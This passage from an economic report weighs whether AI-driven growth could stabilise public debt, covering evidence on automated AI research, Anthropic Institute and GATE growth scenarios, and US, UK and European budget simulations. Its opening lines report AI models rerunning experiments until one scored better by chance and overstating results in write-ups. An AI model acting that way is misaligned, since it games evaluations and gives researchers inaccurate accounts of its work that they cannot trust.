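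Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. A human researcher would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time AI saves. Newer models that appeared to know the paper did better but still fell short of its result, so they had difficulty carrying out an idea even when they didn't have to invent it.

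This was only one task, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast. AI can do more when the method is already known. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague instruction. That saves researchers time, but the six-year singularity assumes fully automated software research, which would also require AI to find new methods reliably.

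Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI already does, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as one of three indicators for the public to track. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

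Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude investigated how staff had done them. A separate copy of Claude gave the ratings, so the figures depend on a model's judgement of its own contribution. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that almost all evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release, and that it is too thin to support forecasts.

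Suppose every research laboratory in the economy immediately reached Anthropic's August level, and the 26 percent of work that AI leads became free. Research effort would rise by 35 percent if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and by 83 percent if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. TFP would then be about 3 to 7 percent higher after ten years, whereas growth of 4 to 5 percent requires a gain of 14 to 21 percent. The calculation leaves out time saved on work where AI only collaborates, but AI-led work isn't free, and most laboratories are far behind Anthropic.

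People's time is already a constraint at Anthropic. Company researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August, counting only agents that staff use interactively. Output per person also rose, including code written and contracts processed. But reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so many now build tools to monitor agents instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had become a bottleneck by June.

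AI research is only a small part of all research, so economy-wide TFP depends more on what happens in other fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of natural science papers which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many as those who don't. If papers were a good measure of research effort, and all researchers could achieve the same increase, that would be enough for growth of about 4 percent a year for a decade. But productive scientists may be more likely to use AI, and a paper can add very little to knowledge. The study also found that the range of topics had narrowed by almost 5 percent.

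Bazzichi and colleagues show why companies might also use AI for less ambitious research. A company profits from a breakthrough until a competitor comes up with something better. AI makes breakthroughs easier, but it also helps competitors catch up sooner, which reduces the reward for a risky project. In their model, companies at first attempt more radical innovations as automation increases, but under some conditions they turn to small improvements once AI does enough of the research. Technology can still advance faster if those improvements come often enough, but in some of their simulations progress eventually slows.

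AI can also draw scientists towards neglected questions. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. That research found that basic work on proteins whose structure had previously been unknown increased relative to work on those with known structures. Any effect on TFP would come after researchers had turned some of that work into drugs or industrial processes and tested them.

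## Scenarios for 2030 and beyond

Several groups of economists have combined automation, investment and research in a single model and simulated the economy year by year. Growth in these simulations ranges from 2.4 to about 30 percent a year, depending on the assumptions. The highest rates come from models in which AI can eventually do every job and investment rises far above today's level.

### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

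Korinek and colleagues constructed three scenarios for the American economy up to the start of 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They published them through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The company earns more if firms adopt AI quickly, and Anton Korinek is its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). The scenarios come without probabilities. Anyone can try other assumptions in an online version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

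The model divides work into tasks and weights them by wages. The share of all work done with AI is the share of tasks AI can affect multiplied by the share of that work for which people use it. AI raises productivity on the work it is used for by some percentage, either by helping a worker or by doing the task alone. Automation may also create new tasks for people.

In the model, only workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) use AI. These occupations employ 62 percent of American workers. Records of how people in each occupation use Claude suggest that AI affected 14 percent of all tasks in mid-2026, the model's starting point. Korinek and colleagues put AI use on those tasks at 10 percent. This is lower than the 18 percent of firms that use AI, because most of these firms use it for only a few things.

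| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect (percent) | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work for which people use AI (percent) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of all work done with AI (percent) | 1.4 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Productivity gain on that work (percent) | 35–57 | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of that work AI does alone (percent) | 50–90 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
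| New human tasks per 100 automated | 0–50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The next table shows the results at the start of 2030. Growth in the final year is a log change, meaning the change in the natural logarithm of GDP over the year. This is slightly smaller than the ordinary percentage change, so the 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario equals ordinary growth of 16.6 percent.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
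|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 (percent) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Average GDP growth, 2024 to 2030 (percent a year) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| GDP above baseline (percent) | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| TFP above baseline (percent) | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Capital stock above baseline (percent) | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Labour share (percent of income) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
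| Average wage, difference from baseline (percent) | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Cognitive wages, difference from baseline (percent) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, difference from baseline (percent) | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Unemployment rate (percent) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers (percent) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

The 5.4 percent growth in the substantial scenario would be more than enough to stabilise American debt, but it is the rate for a single year. Growth in that scenario averages about 3.4 percent from 2024 to 2030, and still only about 4 percent over the three and a half years from mid-2026, when the scenarios start to separate. The extreme scenario averages 6.9 percent from 2024 to 2030 and about 10 percent from mid-2026.

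These figures are for the United States. If AI added as much to GDP in Europe as it does in the substantial scenario, growth from 2024 to 2030 would average about 2.4 percent a year in the euro area, assuming it would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, and about 2.9 percent in Britain. The actual gain would probably be smaller in countries with more manufacturing and less office work.

### What AI would have to do

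In the substantial scenario, AI does about a fifth of today's cognitive work by 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by 36 percent. In the extreme scenario, it does almost half of all cognitive work, at less than half the original cost.

Growth in any one year depends mostly on how much new work AI takes on during that year. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and its use both follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly and then steepen. The model multiplies the two, so most of the increase in work done with AI comes late. The share of work done with AI rises from about 7 to 12 percent during 2029 in the substantial scenario, and from about 17 to 30 percent in the extreme one. AI would have to take on an extra 5 percent of the economy's work in a year to produce growth of 5 percent, and an extra 13 percent to produce growth of 15 percent.

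Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines have historically taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If we count only the work AI does alone, the pace in 2029 would be roughly twice as fast in the substantial scenario and eight times as fast in the extreme one.

Growth of 15 percent could not last long on these assumptions. In the model, AI does only cognitive work, and at the 2029 pace it would run out of such work to take over in about two and a half years. Double-digit growth through the 2030s would require robots that take over physical jobs just as quickly, or some other source of growth.

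Growth of 4 to 5 percent could continue after 2030. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in that year, but if the curves of their substantial scenario continue, AI does about 80 percent of today's cognitive work by 2036. Their equations then give average growth of about 6.5 percent a year from 2026 to 2036, provided everyone AI displaces finds another job. This would require more than a quarter of cognitive workers to change occupations and a capital stock about 80 percent larger than in the baseline. If the modest scenario's curves continue instead, growth averages less than 3 percent a year over the same ten years.

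Today's data give little evidence of which scenario the economy is following, because the scenarios differ little until after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

### What the public's answers imply

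Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and how much people would use it. They also asked how much time AI saves, how often it would work alone and how long displaced workers would take to find a job. They then ran the model separately on each complete set of answers. In the median result, GDP grows by 5.3 percent in the final year and ends up 8.6 percent above the baseline, close to the substantial scenario.

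Nobody in the survey forecast GDP, so these growth rates depend on the model as well as on the answers. The answers were also inconsistent. Answers to the eight-task question imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. But cognitive workers' median answer about their own jobs was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. In that case, AI would be able to do only 17 percent of all work in the economy, less than in the modest scenario. People may overestimate how easily AI could do jobs they don't know well, or underestimate how easily it could do their own.

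### How much capital the economy can add

In the substantial scenario, TFP is only 3.1 percent above the baseline, but GDP is 8.3 percent above it. By the usual rule of thumb, investment makes the GDP gain one and a half times the TFP gain, so GDP would be less than 5 percent above the baseline. The model's GDP gain is larger because automation needs a lot of capital. When AI takes over a task, computers replace a worker, who then needs equipment in a new job. Extra capital accounts for about two thirds of the GDP gain.

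The assumption about the supply of capital is therefore crucial. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price, the amount a firm pays to use a machine for a year. The table shows the results for other values, with everything else unchanged.

| Extra capital per 1 percent rise in rental price (percent) | Substantial: GDP above baseline (percent) | Substantial: average growth, 2024–2030 (percent a year) | Substantial: average wage, difference from baseline (percent) | Extreme: GDP above baseline (percent) | Extreme: average growth, 2024–2030 (percent a year) | Extreme: average wage, difference from baseline (percent) |
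|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 21.3 | 5.4 | −9.2 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 32.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 37.2 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 43.3 | 8.3 | 30.1 |

Growth in the substantial scenario averages less than 4 percent, even with unlimited capital. In the extreme scenario it averages more than 5 percent even if capital is scarce, but workers would then earn less on average than without AI.

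The standard value of 3 looks high, and Korinek and colleagues concede that it exceeds what five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build within a year or two and finance with money from around the world.

In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. Raising it as much as the substantial scenario requires would still take extra investment of roughly 12 percent of GDP a year from mid-2026 to 2030. The extreme scenario would take about half of GDP a year, more than twice total US investment today. Americans would have to cut their consumption drastically or borrow most of the money abroad. Cheaper chips could reduce the cost, but the model doesn't distinguish chips from other kinds of capital, such as buildings.

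### Models with faster growth

In Epoch AI's GATE model of the world economy, growth reaches about 30 percent a year by 2035 on the default settings, according to Cunningham. Spending on chips and research increases the world's computing power in the model, so developers can train AI that does more kinds of tasks and run more copies of it. The copies raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, *GATE*, 2025).

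GATE differs from the Anthropic Institute model mainly in how much AI can produce once it can do a task. In that model's extreme scenario, AI slightly more than doubles productivity on the work it takes over. In GATE, the number of "digital workers" on a task can grow as long as there is computing power to run them, so a task can soon have far more digital workers than it ever had human ones.

Suppose AI can do a third of all tasks and computing power is so plentiful that these tasks no longer limit output. The displaced workers move to the other two thirds, so each of those tasks has 1.5 times as many people. With GATE's default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 and a capital share of 35 percent, output nearly doubles before any extra investment in ordinary equipment. If this took five years, it would add about 14 percent a year to growth. GATE's default settings let people change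 jobs instantly and at no cost, which Erdil and colleagues acknowledge could lead to a relatively aggressive estimate of how fast AI will affect the economy.

Investment in GATE is also far higher than in the real world. A benevolent planner, who by default knows in advance how AI will develop, decides how much the world invests. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so automating all labour is worth enough that the planner spends heavily from the start. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Actual investment was a small fraction of that, so the world was off the model's default path from the first year. If investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and developers keep only part of the benefit of their research, the optimal figure falls to about 15 percent of world output.

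Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the instant shift of a fifth of world output to AI as unrealistic. It attributes some of GATE's unrealistic predictions to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when much of the work would need robots. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster. Ege Erdil, one of GATE's authors, does not predict that growth in the United States will average 30 percent over the next ten years. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, Erdil expects such growth to take longer and points to uncertainty about the model itself.

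In a 2024 paper, Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared gradual automation at the historical pace with two scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within 20 years or within five, as Korinek explains in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. According to Cunningham's summary, full automation within 20 years raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18 percent a year. Wages fall by around 85 percent, because people then compete with machines for every task.

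In the five-year scenario, output doubles every four years, growing about 19 percent a year. Growth is similar in the two scenarios because, once machines can do everything, it depends mainly on how much the economy invests and how much each machine produces. Faster progress in AI makes the boom start sooner but not much stronger. If a year's output equalled two thirds of the capital stock and machines lost 5 percent of their value a year, growth of 18 percent would require people to save about 35 percent of their income.

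The 18 percent growth in the Korinek and Suh model can continue, but the 15 percent growth in the extreme Anthropic scenario comes from a quick switch to AI in office work and ends when the switch is complete. Forecasts of 10 to 20 percent growth over many years therefore rely on something like full automation, including physical work.

### Robots, demand and politics

The Anthropic Institute scenarios leave out robots, and this is the omission most likely to make them too low after 2030. Robots could do some of the non-cognitive work, which accounts for 38 percent of wages. That would relieve the shortage of workers that raises non-cognitive wages by a third in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say the lack of robotics is the main reason they end their projections when they do.

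Growth could fall short of these scenarios if demand is weak. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, the model calculates what the economy can produce, but not whether people can afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent above the baseline, while capital income is 81 percent above it. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less. Unless the owners of capital spend or invest nearly all their gains, firms would sell less than they could produce and growth would be lower. A financial crisis, which the model also leaves out, could lower growth too by cutting off investment.

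The model includes unemployment, which arises because wages adjust slowly and displaced workers need time to find new jobs. How quickly wages adjust has a fairly small effect on output. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' wages adjusted immediately, they would fall 42 percent below the baseline, few people would lose their jobs, and GDP would be 37 percent above the baseline. If wages were very rigid, almost a quarter of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but GDP would still be 29 percent above the baseline.

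Saving matters more, because if people save less when they expect to be richer, there is less money for investment just when AI requires more of it. Korinek and colleagues do not include this response. In their extreme scenario, owners of capital earn 8.3 percent a year after depreciation while the economy grows by 15.4 percent. They acknowledge that adding the usual link between growth and interest rates could raise the return considerably. Firms would then find fewer machines worth buying, so growth would probably be slower.

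In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) let saving respond to transformative AI. They divide the world into 17 regions and assume that automation reduces labour's share of American income ten times as fast as on current trends. In the model, people everywhere run down their savings because they expect to be richer, while firms want to invest more, so interest rates rise sharply. Until the middle of the century, the world's capital stock grows more slowly than it would without transformative AI.

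The United States still does well in their simulation because it adopts the new technology early and attracts investment from the rest of the world. Its GDP is 71 to 75 percent above the baseline by 2050, which adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth for a quarter of a century. With baseline growth of 2 percent, that would sustain growth of about 4 percent. If the technology also depends on scarce highly skilled workers, the gain is about half as large. World GDP in 2050 is almost unchanged, since countries with cheap labour and expensive capital adopt later and lose investment in the meantime. Rich European countries also have expensive labour, so they would probably adopt early too. The tenfold acceleration is an assumption, and Benzell and Ye don't estimate how likely it is.

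Politics could slow adoption, one of the most important inputs in the Anthropic Institute model. In the substantial scenario, if rules or public opposition kept adoption in 2030 at 30 percent instead of 40, AI would add about a quarter less to GDP, and growth from 2024 to 2030 would average about 3 percent. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that AI would become very good but enter the economy more slowly, Michigan Public reports.

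Opposition would probably be strongest in the extreme scenario, where unemployment would be higher than in any year since the Second World War. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its baseline and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The United States spends about that much on Social Security and Medicare together, but no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

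## Budget simulations of an AI boom

The estimate that growth of about 4.1 percent would stabilise American debt assumes that the primary deficit stays fixed as a share of GDP. Budget simulations instead estimate how faster growth would change taxes, benefits and interest payments. In the most favourable simulations, growth of around 3 percent stops the debt ratio rising, while in others faster growth hardly helps. The results differ mainly because economists disagree about whether public spending would grow with the economy.

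### How faster growth reaches the budget

Tax revenue rises roughly in line with GDP, because governments tax wages, profits and spending. It can rise faster if tax thresholds go up only with prices, since people whose pay outpaces inflation then move into higher tax brackets. Estimates of this effect, called bracket creep, vary a lot. Bales, who simulates American debt up to 2056, assumes that every extra 1 percent of GDP raises federal revenue by 1.53 percent. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses CBO estimates that imply about 1.05 percent. If AI made GDP 16 percent larger, revenue as a share of GDP would rise by about 1.5 percentage points on the first assumption and 0.14 points on the second.

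The effect of a boom on pension spending depends on how the law links pensions to wages and prices. In the United States, a new retiree's Social Security pension reflects average wage growth over their career. After that it rises only with prices. If real wages grow by 1.5 percent a year, a pension loses 26 percent of its value relative to wages over twenty years of retirement. With wage growth of 4 percent, it loses 54 percent. If everyone drew a pension for twenty years, the faster wage growth would eventually lower pension spending by about a fifth relative to wages. Britain would save much less, because its "triple lock" raises every state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent, so existing pensions rise at least as fast as wages.

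Public pay tends to follow private pay, because governments must compete for nurses, teachers and soldiers. Health spending also tends to grow with national income. AI could lower health spending by cutting administration, which accounts for about a quarter of American health costs. But Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, expects hospitals and insurers to keep much of the saving. With better medicine, people would also draw pensions and need care for longer.

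Interest rates would probably rise too. CBO expects them to go up by about as many percentage points as TFP growth does.

AI could also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who usually pay less tax on it. In the United States the top federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Much capital is also held in tax-advantaged retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

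Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimates that the government loses 1.9 percent of GDP in tax whenever 10 percent of GDP moves from wages to profits, because the average tax rate is 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits. In the OBR's scenario, wages fall from 40 to 20 percent of GDP by 2075–76, and tax revenue falls from 38 to just under 35 percent of GDP.

That scenario leaves GDP unchanged, whereas an AI boom would raise it. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the labour share falls by about 15 percentage points and GDP ends up 32 percent above the baseline. In Britain, at the OBR's tax rates, this would reduce revenue as a share of GDP by almost 3 percentage points, but revenue in pounds would still be more than 20 percent above the baseline. Whether that would cover public spending depends on how much spending had risen by then.

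### Simulations for the United States

Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's projection, in which federal debt reaches 175 percent of GDP in 2056, and add several kinds of AI boom. In the mildest, AI raises annual TFP growth in the business sector by half a percentage point more than CBO already expects, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is 5 percent above CBO's projection after ten years and 16 percent above it after thirty. Debt still rises to 136 percent of GDP, 39 percentage points less than without the boom.

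Lower public spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of those 39 points, and higher revenue for only 2. The remaining 7 come from the combined effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt. Most of the improvement therefore requires Congress to let public spending grow more slowly than the economy. The spending that Congress sets each year, which includes defence, transport, education and research, would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would regard this as a continuation of present policy. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other annual spending has shown none for six.

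If all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households, debt is 49 points lower instead of 39, because these households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with an average of 20.6 percent. Adding job losses that affect about 3 million people at any time doesn't change the result, but this is because other people in the simulation work enough to make up for the lost labour, and the calculation omits extra benefits for people without jobs.

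The most disruptive scenario from Dynan and colleagues doubles the boost to TFP growth to one percentage point. Unemployment rises by 2 points, labour force participation falls by 4, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. GDP is 35 percent higher after thirty years, but the ratio of debt to GDP is again only 49 points lower, because they assume a tax rate of 15 percent on this income. If the rate were 25.9 percent, the average for rich households, the ratio would be 94 points lower, at about 81 percent, which is less than today.

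The 15 percent rate is a rough estimate. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the new capital income comes from investments that earn just enough to cover their cost, taxed at about 10 percent. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28 percent. They average the two rates and lower the result to account for tax evasion. If most of the gains went to a few AI companies as very large profits, the rate could be closer to 28 percent, and the shift of income from labour to capital would cost the government little.

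The Yale Budget Lab gives job losses a larger role. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes the lab's May 2026 simulation, in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. Without AI, debt would reach 118 percent of GDP in 2035. If AI raises productivity and displaced workers find new jobs, debt would stay at about 100 percent. GDP growth in this case would probably be a little under 3 percent a year.

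If some workers instead leave the labour force and the government pays each of them about $5,500 a year, similar to current unemployment benefits, debt reaches 108 percent. If it pays them $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112 percent. Job losses combined with the higher payment would cancel two thirds of the improvement.

In the lab's second simulation, from July, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and labour's share of income falls. Federal revenue is $216 billion higher in 2030, about a tenth of the deficit CBO expects that year. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour's share did not fall, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*, which summarises an account in *The New York Times*. The 2030 figure makes the effect of growth look small because the extra revenue compounds in later years.

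Riedl, a budget specialist at Brookings, estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. More effective tax collection and a smaller federal workforce could bring the 2036 gain to about $1 trillion. Riedl then subtracts $250 billion for displaced workers and $240 billion for higher interest rates, and adds some interest savings from lower borrowing, which leaves a net improvement of about $600 billion. The 2036 deficit would otherwise be $4.4 trillion if Congress extends present policies.

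Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find the largest improvement in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*: "a once-in-a-generation productivity shock" could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036. But they list five side effects that could together offset more than half of the gain: longer lives, a shift of income to capital, fewer people in work, higher interest rates and an arms race in military AI.

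Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the size of several of these effects. Higher interest rates would add about $60 billion to the deficit in 2036, and extra defence spending would add more than $350 billion over the decade. Longer lives would add as many as 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, at a cost of $42,000 each, or about $126 billion a year. These sums are small next to a gain of $2.2 trillion, so most of the loss must come from the lighter taxation of capital and from fewer people working. About 6 million people leave the workforce in the disruptive scenarios.

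The table compares the American simulations, including one by Kevin Khang, an economist at the fund manager Vanguard, reported in Reuters' *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*.

| Simulation | Growth assumption | Without the boom | With the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bales | Productivity growth up 0.2 points | Debt 185 percent of GDP in 2056 | 161 percent |
| Bales | Productivity growth up 0.4 points | Debt 185 percent of GDP in 2056 | 139 percent |
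| Dynan and colleagues, gains shared evenly | TFP growth up 0.5 points | Debt 175 percent of GDP in 2056 | 136 percent |
| Dynan and colleagues, gains to the richest fifth | TFP growth up 0.5 points | Debt 175 percent of GDP in 2056 | 126 percent |
| Dynan and colleagues, gains to capital | TFP growth up 1 point | Debt 175 percent of GDP in 2056 | 126 percent |
| Yale Budget Lab, full employment | Productivity growth of 2.5 percent for five years | Debt 118 percent of GDP in 2035 | 100 percent |
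| Yale Budget Lab, job losses | The same | Debt 118 percent of GDP in 2035 | 108–112 percent |
| Khang (Vanguard) | GDP growth of 3 percent until 2040 | Debt 180 percent of GDP by the late 2030s | 120 percent |
| Riedl | Productivity growth up 1 point | Deficit $4.4 trillion in 2036 | $3.8 trillion |
| Harris and colleagues, before side effects | "Once-in-a-generation" shock | Deficit about 6 percent of GDP | 2 percent in 2036 |

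### Why the results differ

Riedl's $834 billion is about 1.8 percent of GDP in 2036. An extra point of growth for ten years makes GDP about 10 percent larger, and the federal government collects roughly 18 percent of GDP, so the $834 billion is the ordinary tax revenue on the extra output. All of it would reduce the deficit only if spending stayed the same, and none of it would if spending also rose by 10 percent.

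Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, thinks the second case is closer to the truth. He expects AI to have a tiny effect on American debt over the next decade, Reuters reports, and to add less growth than most of these simulations assume. Social Security, which makes up a fifth of federal spending, follows average wages, and other labour costs that the government covers would rise along with private pay. His argument about pensions is strongest for people who have yet to retire, because pensions already being paid rise only with prices. The government would therefore still save some money unless Congress raised those pensions.

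Past booms suggest that Congress would spend part of the gain or return it to taxpayers. The budget surpluses of the late 1990s disappeared within a few years, partly because of tax cuts. Federal revenue as a share of GDP has shown no trend for six decades, although bracket creep should have raised it.

Faster growth can even increase the deficit. Federal spending other than interest is about 20 percent of GDP. If an extra $100 of output all goes to capital and brings in $15 of tax, while spending rises in step with GDP by $20, the government has to borrow $5 more. AI's effects on health could also increase the deficit. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) models AI's effects on death rates, the price of health care, demand for it and productivity. Depending on the combination, AI raised the annual deficit in 2044 by as much as 1 percent of GDP or lowered it by as much as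 1.5 percent of GDP.

Different assumptions about interest rates also widen the range of results. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, debt in 2056 would be a further 12 points lower if faster growth did not raise interest rates. Bales holds rates at 4.3 percent. This assumption and strong bracket creep explain why he gets a larger fall in debt from a smaller boost to growth. In another version, he assumes that investors accept lower rates because the budget outlook is better. Debt in 2056 is then 113 percent of GDP instead of 139, but he calls this an extreme case because growth theory predicts higher rates.

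How much an AI boom appears to reduce debt also depends on the baseline. Khang projects debt of 120 percent of GDP with a boom, the same as CBO projects for 2036 without one. His boom appears to help a lot because he expects debt to reach 180 percent if AI disappoints, with slower growth and nervous lenders demanding higher interest.

Some of the pessimism comes from asking whether AI would balance the budget, which is much harder than holding the ratio of debt to GDP steady. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that "the budget may balance without us doing anything". Riedl calculates that balancing it would take productivity growth of about 5.5 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent now, and that even then higher interest rates and support for displaced workers would leave a deficit. With real growth of 4 percent and inflation of 2 percent, the government could run a total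 deficit of 5.7 percent of GDP, about what CBO expects for 2026, without raising the debt ratio.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

In the OBR's long-run projections, the effect of faster productivity growth on British public debt depends on government spending. In the baseline, productivity grows by 1.4 percent a year and debt reaches about 300 percent of GDP in 2075–76, mostly because of pensions and health care. If productivity grows 0.4 percentage points faster, debt reaches about 180 percent. But if the government then spends the same share of GDP as in the baseline, debt ends up only slightly below 300 percent. The OBR considers this spending assumption closer to how British governments have behaved over the past fifty years.

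AI would probably provide only part of that extra growth. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, with a range of less than 0.1 to 0.8.

David Miles, a member of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in July 2026 that productivity growth of roughly 2.2 percent would hold the debt ratio steady, provided governments saved part of the proceeds (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The calculation also assumes that the budget will already have improved by 2.9 percent of GDP by 2030–31. Successive governments have promised such improvements since the pandemic but have not delivered them.

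The OBR assumes that Britain's tax thresholds rise with earnings, so its projections include no extra revenue from bracket creep. If thresholds rose only with prices, income tax revenue would grow by 6 percent of GDP by 2075–76, even at baseline growth. By then, people across about two thirds of the income distribution could be paying the higher rate of 40 percent or more, which would discourage work. If AI made wages grow faster, this would happen sooner.

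The OECD expects public debt in rich countries as a group to rise from 110 percent of GDP to about 150 percent in 2036. It told Reuters that an AI productivity surge could lower the 2036 figure by 10 percentage points, a quarter of the expected increase, provided AI also raises employment.

There seems to be no comparable official simulation for the euro area. A simple calculation suggests that spending decisions would matter even more there than in the United States, because euro-area governments spend close to half of GDP. If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth for ten years, GDP would be 5 percent larger. If spending stayed on its old path, the primary balance would improve by about 2.3 percent of GDP, more than enough to eliminate the present primary deficit of 1.6 percent. If spending rose with GDP, the primary deficit would stay the same as a share of GDP, and faster growth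 would lower the debt ratio by less than half a point a year.

European countries could also fail to collect some of the tax revenue from an AI boom. The OBR warns that profits from AI may go to companies abroad or to parts of the economy that are hard to tax. If an American company sells software that replaces office workers in a European country, that country's government loses income tax and social contributions but may collect little tax on the company's profit.

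The IMF has concentrated on what could go wrong. Its *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) considers the risk to public debt if investors lost confidence in AI and American share prices fell by 20 percent. The Fund's fiscal economists also worry that AI could erode the income and payroll taxes that pay for social programmes, according to the Miami Herald's *The IMF just issued a warning governments did not want to hear*.

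### Growth of 10 to 20 percent

None of these simulations covers growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. The highest GDP growth rate any of them specifies is Yale's 3.3 percent. Riedl's figure of 5.5 percent is the productivity growth needed to balance the budget, and Riedl does not simulate the path of debt at that rate.

The first column of the next table repeats the earlier ten-year calculation for American debt, with a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP and a real interest rate of 1.4 percent. Each later column adds one change to the column before it. In the second column, the interest rate on new borrowing rises one for one with growth, but the government refinances only a fifth of its old debt each year. In the third, all income beyond what 2 percent growth would have produced goes to capital and yields 27 percent less tax than average income, in line with Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent.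 In the last, half of non-interest spending grows 2 percent a year and the other half grows with GDP.

| Growth (percent a year) | Debt after ten years, interest rate unchanged (percent of GDP) | Interest rate rises with a lag | Extra income also goes to capital | Half of spending also stops following GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 93 | 109 | 116 | 101 |
| 10 | 63 | 95 | 111 | 79 |
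| 20 | 32 | 78 | 103 | 50 |

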